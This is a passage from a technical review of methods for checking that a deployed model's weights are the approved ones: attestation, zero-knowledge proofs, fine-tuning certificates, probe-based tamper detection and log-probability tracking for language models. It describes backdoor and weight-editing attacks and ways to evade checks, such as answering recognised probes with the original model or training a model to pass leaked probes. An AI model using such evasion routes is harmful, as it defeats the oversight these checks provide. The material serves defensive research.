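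Block hashes can already locate changes, and a backup copy repairs them exactly. A fragile watermark adds convenience for a device that has no room for a backup and no connection to fetch one. Abuadbba and colleagues also argue that a separate signature can get lost or removed, but a checker can reject any model that arrives without one. Watermark users also have a secret to protect, because anyone who knows enough to check either of these marks can also forge it. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but they can't use that key to forge one.

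Neither scheme transfers easily to language models stored in bfloat16, which keeps only the top 16 bits of a 32-bit number. Converting a self-embedded model to that format deletes the whole nine-bit check and seven of the eleven XOR bits, so a routine conversion would look like tampering.

### Attestation of weights on another machine

A customer cannot rely on a provider to report the digest of its weights, because a dishonest provider could return the approved digest while serving another model. Attestation addresses this problem by having the chips sign the evidence. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

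Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service for a language model:

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, encrypts its memory, and hashes the operating system kernel and boot files.
2. A program in the boot files verifies the disk, which extends the check to the rest of the operating system and the software that runs the model.
3. The GPU joins through an encrypted channel.
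4. The software hashes the weights and compares the digest with the expected one.
5. The software creates a key pair that identifies it to customers.
6. The customer checks the signed attestation report against the published software and uses the public key to confirm that the connection ends inside the protected machine.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU cannot do this by itself and must work with a CPU technology such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The GPU signs its part of the evidence with a private key that, according to NVIDIA, the manufacturer fuses into the chip and never exposes to software.

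The customer can then rely on a hash check without seeing the weights. If the weights are public, the customer can compute the correct digest independently. If they are private, the customer can confirm only that a model name always goes with the same digest, which reveals later changes but does not verify the first version.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one NVIDIA H100.

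| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They consider the last row the most important, because providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The extra 11 milliseconds before the first token would hardly bother anyone in a chat. But the figures come from a small model on a single GPU. I would not assume that the 3% carries over to larger models, which run across several GPUs that must also protect the data passing between them.

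### What attestation leaves to trust

The customer still has to trust the chip manufacturer, the published software and whoever reviewed that software. If the approved software contained a malicious component, the report would still be valid. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe an attack that such a component could carry out. In the lab of their security company, Stealthium, a malicious Python module changed a model's answers by using rank-one model editing to rewrite its weights in GPU memory. Stealthium has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a tool for detecting such attacks, but the attack needs only code that can reach the loaded weights.

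NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. After that, the customer relies on the protected environment to keep intruders out, and a module that gets in later will not appear in the original report. The customer also has to check the key on every connection, since a provider could attest one machine and send some requests to another.

Several groups have shown on real hardware that attackers can change GPU memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes such an attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 that flipped one bit in the exponent of one weight. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that this flip cut a model's accuracy from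 80% to 0.1%.

A later attack, GeForge, gives much finer control. It flips bits in the tables that map GPU memory, which lets the attacker read and write that memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. On the RTX 3060 machine, the researchers then gained full control of the host computer. An attacker with that access could presumably install any weights they liked while the file on disk still matched its signature.

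These demonstrations used workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6 memory, not the H100 in the overhead test, so they do not show that attestation on an H100 fails. But they indicate that checking the file once is not enough, and one defence is to keep checking the weights as the model runs. Gao and colleagues summarise a 2021 scheme by Li and colleagues that stores check bits in a separate memory and sets any block of weights that fails the check to zero.

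Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announces a demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning undetected by traditional security controls. In the scenario, the attacker already controls a privileged component. Trusted execution environments are meant to keep out the host's operating system and administrators, so they should block some such attacks, but not those from a compromised component inside the protected machine.

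Model developers have begun to use attestation for the opposite purpose, to protect their weights from the customers who run them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, and its chips sign a report that ties this challenge to the running software and a transport key. The broker releases the decryption key to that machine only after checking the signatures, the certificates and the freshness of the evidence.

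OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an H100 GPU and cloud servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration instead runs in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its suite of 91 tests skips cryptographic verification of the GPU, so passing it shows that the software's logic works but not that any hardware is secure. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

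### Proofs and lighter checks of each answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that particular weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights and without trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights but hides their values. For each answer, the provider translates the network's arithmetic into a large system of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy those equations. The customer checks the proof, which is far smaller than the model.

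The provider has to do the extra computation. Cai and colleagues cite zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) as an example of the heavy overhead for large models. It needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, when the run itself normally takes a fraction of a second. At that speed, a provider might prove an occasional answer as a spot check, but not every answer.

Lighter checks don't provide the cryptographic guarantee, and they require the checker to have a copy of the weights. In TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact record of the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and answer through their own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small numerical differences. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process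 all the tokens of a finished text at once.

A provider might cheat by generating the answer with a cheaper model and then running it through the approved model to produce the record. Token-DiFR, from the *DiFR* paper mentioned earlier, makes this harder by checking the tokens. The provider and checker agree on the random seed used to pick each token, so the checker can work out which token the approved model should have chosen. Small numerical differences occasionally change the choice even when the provider runs the approved model, but a different model causes mismatches more often. The paper reports a ROC AUC above 0.999 for detecting four-bit quantisation from about 300 tokens.

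TOPLOC and Token-DiFR suit open models, where an auditor can obtain the weights and check a random sample of answers. For a closed model, the customer has to rely on attestation, a full proof or an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

### Certifying that an update stayed within limits

All these checks treat an authorised update as a new model. A regulator or customer may instead want to allow fine-tuning, but only of an agreed kind. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed a certificate for this. The developer of the base model publishes a commitment to its weights W₀. Whoever fine-tunes it publishes a commitment to the new weights W* and a zero-knowledge proof that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ obeys a stated limit. The limit applies to each block of weights separately and takes one of three forms:

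- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is a sum of at most r products of a column and a row, as a LoRA update is.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights differ.

To show that Δ has rank at most r, the fine-tuner encodes it as a polynomial in two variables and commits to r simpler products that should add up to that polynomial. The checker tests whether the sum and the polynomial match at a random point. If the rank is above r, they match with probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. To show that Δ is sparse, the fine-tuner commits to a list of at most k changes, and the checker compares a random weighted sum of the listed changes with the same sum over Δ. If Δ contains a change that isn't on the list, the two sums will almost certainly differ.

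The norm test gives each change in a block a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and repeats this m times. A large overall change tends to produce large totals. The fine-tuner proves that every total is below a threshold without revealing the totals.

Shang and colleagues tested each certificate 500 times against a fine-tuner who broke the limit, using blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

| Limit | Violation | Rejected | Proof size | Time to produce | Time to check |
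|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | Rank 16 | 500 | 2.2 KB | 28.6 s | 0.02 ms |
| 100 changed weights | 500 changed weights | 500 | 15 KB | 49.4 s | 0.10 ms |
| Norm ε | Norm 1.5ε | 498 | 67 KB | 19.2 s | 0.39 ms |

None of the certificates rejected an update that stayed within its limit. The specialised methods matter because a general-purpose proof of the norm limit would have taken about 11 hours for one such block.

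The norm result is hard to reconcile with the published method. The stated threshold is ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is the accepted error rate, which gives 4.4ε for the reported values of m = 40 and δ = 0.005. When a change has a norm of 1.5ε and is spread over many weights, each total roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5ε. At least one of the 40 totals should then exceed the threshold in about 13% of trials, not 99.6%. The proof sketch has a related error, treating an upper bound on the chance of a large total as a lower bound. Limiting the average of the squared totals would separate allowed changes from larger ones much better. Until somebody resolves this, the rank and sparsity certificates are better supported.

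Shang and colleagues also certified a complete model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, after fine-tuning its attention layers with rank-8 LoRA. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 for the full difference in weights. When they tightened the rank limit to 4, every attention layer correctly failed the check. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a finished system's times may differ. At the measured speed, rank certificates for seven billion weights would take a little over three hours on one core, and the work is easy to split across many cores.

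A certificate applies to the weights the fine-tuner committed to, so a customer still needs attestation or a proof of inference to know that the provider is running them. The certificate also limits the form of a change, not its effect, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. The Stealthium attack used a rank-one edit, which would satisfy a rank-8 limit. In the GPT-2 test, the only limit on the token embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, was that at most 200 weights could change, so multiplying one of them by 10³⁸ would have passed. A norm limit on the same block should catch that, but a small, well-aimed edit could satisfy all three limits and still change the model's answers.

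## Image classifiers checked by sending inputs

A customer with neither the weight file nor an attestation can still send inputs and compare the answers with those of the approved model. Researchers first developed this check for image classifiers. A classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so the checker can record the approved model's labels once and later raise an alarm at a single mismatch. Hu and colleagues point out that the methods depend on this stability and fail on language models that sample words at random, which later sections cover.

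Ordinary photographs make poor test inputs, or probes, because a backdoored or compressed classifier still labels most of them as before. Most of the research is therefore about finding better probes.

### Sensitive samples

The Princeton work that started the field is He, Zhang and Lee (2019), *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*. They measure the sensitivity of an image x by how strongly the model's outputs respond to the weights:

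S(x) = Σ_i ‖∂f_i(W, x) / ∂W‖²

where f_i is the model's output for class i and W is the set of weights to protect. It plays a similar role to the Fisher information described earlier, but uses the outputs themselves instead of their logarithms. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with an ordinary image and compute S.
2. Change the pixels in small steps that increase S, and stop before the image looks different from the original.
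3. Repeat this to build a pool of 500 images.
4. Pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. When a neuron outputs zero, changes to the weights connected to it don't show in the answer.
5. Record the approved model's labels for these images, then send the same images to the deployed model later and compare.

The owner needs the weights to prepare the images, but anyone can run the check with labels alone. In the experiments, W covered only the last layer, because every attack known to He and colleagues changed that layer.

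The tests covered four changes. The first was a backdoor that made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same actor. The second and third corrupted the training data of a traffic sign classifier so that it misread stop signs, in one case as any other sign and in the other as a 100 km/h limit. The fourth compressed an image classifier to a quarter of its size by storing its weights less precisely. The table gives the share of checks that missed each change.

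| Change | 1 probe | 3 probes | 8 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

He and colleagues summarise this as over 99.95% detection with fewer than ten queries. The compression figure is doubtful because elsewhere they report needing 18 probes, not eight, to miss fewer than 0.1% of compressed models. The comparison with ordinary images is clearer. To miss only one change in 10,000, a checker needed 38 to 252 ordinary images, depending on the change, but only 3 to 25 sensitive samples.

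More detailed outputs also made changes easier to detect. For the face recogniser, one probe missed 5.93% of changes when the checker saw only the top label, 0.43% when the model also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and 0% when it returned the probabilities of all classes.

These results showed that a few well-chosen images could reveal that a model had been changed. But the attacks made fairly large changes that reliably altered the model's behaviour, and later researchers found that sensitive samples often miss smaller changes.

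### Why inputs near a decision boundary work

A classifier returns the class with the highest score. Let m(x) be the margin, the gap between the two highest scores on image x. A small change Δ to the weights shifts the margin by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. If no third class overtakes them, the label changes only when

−g · Δ > m(x)

Suppose the two highest scores are 0.90 and 0.10. A change must move each by more than 0.40 to alter the label. If the scores are 0.501 and 0.499, a shift of just over 0.001 in each is enough. The checker can therefore look for images with a large gradient, a small margin between the top two scores, or both. Sensitive samples are chosen for a large gradient, without directly controlling the margin. They work well when the checker sees probabilities, but a large shift in probability can still leave the label unchanged.

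The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which their scores tie, so inputs near it have small margins. If K classes almost tie on an input, and a change to the network is equally likely to put any of them ahead, the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K. One such probe would then detect the change 50% of the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real probes lie slightly off the boundary and real changes favour some classes over others. Border inputs are sensitive in language models for the same reason, except that the tie is between tokens.

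### Finding boundary inputs with and without the weights

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find boundary inputs without reading the weights. The method uses an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The checker adds noise to the code of an ordinary image until the classifier gives the reconstruction a different label. The checker then generates more images with noise close to that level, some just inside the boundary and some just outside, and keeps those that still look natural.

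This method needs about 20 reference images, the model's outputs, and training data for the autoencoder. One probe detected 59% of backdoored models on average across two small image datasets, and five probes detected all of them when the reference images covered at least five classes. Like any test built from a live service, it cannot reveal a change made before the first recording.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, instead assume that the owner has the weights and prepares the probes. Their method, IBSF, takes an ordinary image and the K classes that the model considers most likely for it. It then adjusts the pixels to maximise

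−Σ y_i log y_i

where y_i is the probability of class i and the sum covers only those K classes. This pushes their probabilities towards equality, which moves the image to a place where several boundaries meet.

Bai and colleagues argue that sensitivity grows with K, and their experiments support this better than their proof does. In one experiment, they gave a single training image the wrong label and retrained only the last layer of a small classifier on it. One probe detected this change 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. In the proof, they assume that tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, and they measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions. Under that assumption the measure equals log K, but it would also equal log K if nothing had changed, because the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself isn't zero.

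*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by looking for places where the boundary is steep, meaning that the outputs there also respond strongly to the weights. Adjusting an image to increase the gradient in S(x) requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so SDBF uses the size and spread of the raw class scores instead. Like IBSF, it needs the weights to prepare the probes but only labels to run the check. It also spreads the probes over different parts of the boundary.

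Probes have to look ordinary, because a provider who recognised one could answer it with the original model and use the changed model for everyone else. Wang and colleagues, who developed PublicCheck, report that about 25% of its candidate images look natural enough by their measure of visual similarity, compared with 1% of sensitive samples. Bai and colleagues, who developed IBSF, find the changes in their own images and in sensitive samples almost invisible, but show a PublicCheck image in which a wolf's eye is visibly distorted.

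### A comparison on ImageNet

The SDBF paper compares five methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The fifth, MiSentry, is apparently the method that Hu and colleagues describe as choosing inputs on which a group of local models disagree. The table shows how often a single probe detected each change.

| Change | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF, K = 2 | IBSF, K = 10 | SDBF, K = 2 | SDBF, K = 10 |
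|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 35.4% | 42.5% | 84.9% | 56.3% | 88.7% | 62.1% | 91.4% |
| Unlearning | 43.1% | 59.4% | 86.6% | 68.8% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 93.9% |
| Online learning | 56.8% | 55.9% | 88.3% | 66.1% | 90.5% | 73.9% | 93.5% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 82.4% | 89.8% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Pruning | 72.2% | 79.6% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
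| Quantisation | 81.2% | 88.3% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Different architecture | 82.6% | 84.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96.1% |
| Bit flips | 91.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 94.2% |

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular data, and online learning means continuing to train it as new data arrives.

The ranking probably reflects how far each change moves the decision boundary. Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ makes each training step small, so the boundary probably moves very little and only the closest probes change label. Pruning and quantisation alter weights throughout the network and so shift the boundary in many places. The bit flips left the model unable to classify anything properly, so the position of the probes hardly mattered. All the methods scored between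 91% and 95% on the bit flips, but their scores ranged from 35% to 91% on last-layer fine-tuning.

Even when the whole model was replaced with a different architecture, a single probe could miss the change, since two well-trained classifiers agree on many images.

Sensitive samples did worst on last-layer fine-tuning, although their standard design measures sensitivity to those weights. This fits the margin argument, because a change can be too small to overcome the margin even when the gradient is large. In the IBSF experiments, sensitive samples did better against a backdoor that altered the last layer heavily, and slightly outperformed IBSF with K = 2 on two datasets.

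In the same comparison, sensitive samples detected pruning on ImageNet slightly more often than they detected backdoors. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' argument that sensitive samples struggle to detect pruning because it relies on signals similar to those used to choose the samples. Wang and colleagues reported that two PublicCheck probes detected 98% of compressed models, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. But He and colleagues had already published the same 84.4% figure for reduced precision, a different kind of compression from pruning, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

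Bai and colleagues designed both IBSF and SDBF, so an independent comparison would be useful. Both methods show a large gain on the small changes when K rises from 2 to 10, and this matters more than the differences of two or three percentage points at K = 10.

IBSF was also the fastest of the three methods that Bai and colleagues timed in 2024. It took 3.9 seconds to prepare a probe for ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, compared with 17 seconds for PublicCheck and 141 seconds for sensitive samples.

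He et al. guarantee zero false positives because the same model gives the same answer to the same image. This holds only if the arithmetic is also the same. A rounding difference between chips is most likely to change a label when two classes are nearly tied, and the risk grows with the sensitivity of the probe. An owner should therefore test probes on every type of hardware the provider might use and discard those whose labels vary.

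### How much more probes help

If one probe detects a change with probability p, and probes fail independently, then s probes detect it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s

*TamperNN* (2019), an early work on detecting tampered classifiers, uses this formula to set the number of queries. For a 99% chance of detecting the ImageNet fine-tune, the formula implies that a checker would need 11 sensitive samples, 9 PublicCheck probes, 3 MiSentry probes or 2 SDBF probes with K = 10. If ordinary images each detected the change 1% of the time, the checker would need 459 of them.

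Probes may not fail independently, because they all test the same changed model. Suppose half of all changes move the boundary enough that each probe detects them 70% of the time, while the other half are so slight that each probe detects them 1% of the time. A single probe would then detect 35.5% of changes on average, almost the same as for sensitive samples on the ImageNet fine-tune. The formula predicts that five probes would detect 89% of changes, but they would actually detect 52%, because extra probes rarely detect the slight changes.

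*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether probes detect changes independently of each other. With one older boundary method, a single probe detected a backdoored classifier 62.5% of the time and a random pair 86.1%, close to the 85.9% expected if the probes were independent. Gao and colleagues' own method uses pairs of nearly identical images on opposite sides of the same boundary, so that one of them should change label whichever way the boundary moves. A pair detected backdoors 99.6% of the time. But after eight-bit quantisation of the same classifier, one image detected the change 41.3% of the time and a pair only 44.7%, far below the 65.5% expected under independence. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two images are too closely related for the second to add much.

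Their method is still notable for detecting very small changes. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, their pairs detected the change 77.6% of the time. Random pairs from the better of two older methods detected it 49.0% of the time, and ordinary images never did. However, the method adds a secret two-class layer that takes the scores of all the classes as input, so a checker who sees only the top label couldn't apply it.

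The owner can also detect more changes by choosing probes that complement each other. In tests by He and colleagues, one sensitive sample missed 48.9% of compressed models. Two samples chosen to activate different neurons missed 15.6%, compared with the 23.9% expected if their misses were independent.

An attacker who obtains the probes can evade all of them. Bai and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 IBSF probes and had the attacker train the changed model to keep the original labels on every one. Detection fell to zero with those probes but by only about 10% with 1,000 fresh ones, probably because the fresh probes tested other parts of the decision boundary. Owners can limit the damage from a leak by keeping many probes in reserve and using each one only once.

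### Trigger images made from a secret key

A checker can also test a fragile watermark by sending inputs to the model. The owner holds a secret key and a set of trigger images, and the approved model gives those images the labels the key specifies. If later training changes those labels, the checker knows that the model has changed.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, add the mark by retraining the finished classifier. They build trigger images from the key, then train the model in two alternating stages so that it learns the triggers while still labelling normal images correctly. Later malicious fine-tuning makes its answers to the triggers unstable.

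Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, leave the classifier unchanged, so their method is strictly speaking a fingerprint rather than a watermark. They train a second network, a generator, to turn 100 sets of random numbers into 100 test images. Training rewards the generator when the classifier's labels for the images match the key, and when the classifier's probability is spread evenly over several classes. In one sample image made without the second reward, the classifier gave a single class a probability of 99.8%. In another made with it, the top class had 24.5% and five others had about 15% each.

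Retraining slightly lowers a classifier's accuracy. In a test by Yin and colleagues, Zhu's method reduced it from 91.2% to 90.3%. Their own method does not retrain the classifier, so accuracy stayed at 91.2%.

The weight given to the second reward determines whether the generator's images are useful. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of four classifiers for 60 passes through the training data. With a weight of 1, every trigger kept its label and the test missed the change. With a weight of 800, only 23% to 27% of the triggers kept their labels on average, depending on the classifier. On a task with 100 classes instead of 10, the average was 68% even with a weight of 4,000, and at one point 97 of the 100 triggers kept their labels. The test still detected the change, because a single changed label is enough to raise an alarm, but a checker who sent only a few of the triggers could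 have missed it.

Yin and colleagues say that preparing the triggers requires only queries to the classifier. However, the usual way to train a generator like this is to pass gradients back through the classifier, which requires its weights. An owner has the weights, but a customer who wanted to make triggers for a remote model would probably need another way to train the generator.

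## Language models: small changes tested with text and with probabilities

A single changed label is enough to flag a possible change to an image classifier. Language models usually pick each word at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that anyone has altered the model. The checker has to compare two distributions of answers, either by collecting text or, where the API allows it, by reading log probabilities. The best evidence on how much access to log probabilities matters comes from experiments that ran both kinds of test on the same slightly changed models.

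### The TinyChange benchmark

To find the smallest change that a test can detect, researchers need models that differ from the original by known amounts. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark for this purpose as part of their work on log probabilities. It produces 58 altered copies of an open model, in five series. Within each series, the size of the change doubles from one copy to the next. Chauvin and colleagues extended every series in their later work on border inputs.

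| Series | Range in the log probability study | Copies | Range in the border-input study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| LoRA | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 | About one in a million to all |
| Pruning random weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 | About one in a million to all |
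| Random noise added to every weight | Standard deviation of 0.00003 to 1 | 16 | About 10⁻⁹ to 1 |

The log probability study used 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The border-input study used nine models with up to 9 billion weights.

Each fine-tuning step trained the model on one conversation from a public collection of real chats. Chauvin and colleagues used only conversations with GPT-4, because the models under test already write similarly and training on them should change the models little. They also set a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. None of the copies has a planted backdoor, so the benchmark measures whether a test can detect a change, not whether it can detect a harmful one.

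For each test, the researchers compared the original model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered copy 1,000 times, then calculated the ROC AUC from the two sets of scores. To imitate a busy server, they mixed 16 test prompts with 48 ordinary requests. Chips process several requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic, which makes log probabilities fluctuate. Without this noise, log probabilities would have looked more reliable than they are in practice.

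### Log probability tracking

This method uses a one-letter prompt, "x", and a single token of output. The checker takes these steps:

1. Send "x" to the reference model ten times, each time asking for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that support this typically return between 5 and 20.
2. Do the same with the model under test.
3. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. If a reply leaves out a listed token, give it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
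4. Average each token's log probability over the ten replies from each model.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, the result is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of listed tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two models.

The checker uses a permutation test to decide whether S is large enough to indicate a change. The checker pools the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the true split should be no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the true split does. Twenty replies can form two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the p-value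 can be as low as about one in 92,000, which is low enough for hourly checks.

Averaging makes the method sensitive. In the earlier example, a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.89, which lowers its log probability by 0.011. Suppose an unchanged model's log probability for this token varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.005. The difference between two averages of ten requests then has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the drop is about five times the noise.

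The choice of prompt made little difference. Across 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, scored only about 0.01 higher in ROC AUC than the single-letter prompt. Fine-tuning, pruning and noise usually alter weights that the model uses for every prompt, so its output shifts even on an unrelated prompt.

### Two tests that need only text

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues developed at Stanford, compares longer pieces of text. In most of their experiments, the checker uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia. For each prompt, the checker collects about ten completions from the reference model and ten from the API, each up to 50 tokens long. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

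The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two completions from the same set match at 30 of their 50 positions on average, but completions from different sets match at only 27. The MMD is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 27 = 6, before any scaling. If both sets came from the same model, the MMD would be close to zero. To decide whether the difference is more than chance, the checker again shuffles the samples, or draws many pairs of sets from the reference model to see how much the statistic varies.

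With this measure of similarity, the MMD is equivalent to comparing how often each token appears at each position. Two models could therefore combine tokens differently and still have an MMD of zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter measures did worse with small samples. For example, a test that counted only identical completions might find no matches among ten long completions.

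In their own experiments, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Each step used about 24 of the 1,000 training examples, so the steps were larger than the single-example steps in TinyChange.

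The other text test in the comparison uses 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark for language models. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, and the checker records how often it is right. The statistic is the average absolute difference in accuracy per question. This is more sensitive than comparing overall scores, because a gain on one question doesn't cancel out a loss on another.

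### Results with log probabilities and ordinary text

The table shows the results from the log probability study. The pruning column gives the smallest pruned fraction that each test detected with a ROC AUC of at least 0.9.

| Test | Access | ROC AUC (95% confidence interval) | Smallest pruned fraction | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Grey-box | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
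| Benchmark questions | Black-box | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Black-box | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |

Log probability tracking detected pruning 512 times lighter than model equality testing could reliably detect, and the true factor may be larger because 1/1,024 was the smallest fraction tested. The benchmark questions were between the two in sensitivity. Their overall ROC AUC was close to that of log probability tracking, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the averages alone are weak evidence that log probability tracking detects more. The two methods differ much more clearly in their pruning results and cost.

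The low temperature probably helps explain why algebra questions did so much better than 50-token completions. At a temperature of 0.1, a model nearly always gives the same letter unless two letters are almost tied. A few of the 100 questions are likely to be that close, and a small change to the weights can shift the answers to them. The checker still has to ask all 100 questions, and the test does not detect a switch from one wrong letter to another.

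Model equality testing, by contrast, sampled at a temperature of 1. At that setting, random word choice makes even an unchanged model's answers differ widely, and ten completions per prompt are too few to detect a slight shift in the output distribution. The method worked well in its developers' experiments because they tested four-bit quantisation and watermarking, which change the distribution much more than most of the alterations in TinyChange do.

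The yearly costs assume prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They also cover only one answer per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new answers would take ten hours. That delay would still have been short enough to test the abliterated DeepSeek copy while it was online, if that endpoint returned log probabilities. Collecting ten new answers every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking, $1,460 for model equality testing and $3,320 for the benchmark questions.

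### Why LoRA was hard to detect

LoRA was difficult for every method in the log probability study to detect, and it was the only kind of change where log probabilities had no clear advantage. This is probably because LoRA moves the weights much less. In the full measurements for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the five models, it moved them much less than the other kinds of change did.

| Training steps | Distance moved with LoRA | Distance moved with full fine-tuning | Ratio |
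|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

LoRA took 256 steps to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. At least on this model, most of the LoRA copies were therefore closer to the original than the least altered fully fine-tuned copy. Much of the difference in detectability at equal numbers of steps comes from LoRA's smaller changes, so comparing the methods that way makes LoRA look unusually hard to detect.

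Chauvin and colleagues explain the smaller distances by the limited form of a LoRA update. Full fine-tuning can add any matrix A to a weight matrix. Their LoRA updates had a rank of at most 8. The closest rank-8 matrix to A keeps its eight largest singular values, which measure how strongly A stretches its main directions. If σ_i are the singular values in descending order, the sizes of the two updates are

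size of A = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

size of the closest rank-8 update = √(σ₁² + … + σ₈²)

The second is never larger than the first. If LoRA training ends up near the closest rank-8 update, it will usually move the weights less.

This argument explains the direction of the difference but not its size. The largest attention matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B are 896 by 896, so they have at most 896 singular values. The eight largest must account for at least 8/896 of the sum of the squared singular values. The closest rank-8 update can therefore be at most √(896/8), or about 11, times smaller than the full update, but the measured ratio after one step was 3,000.

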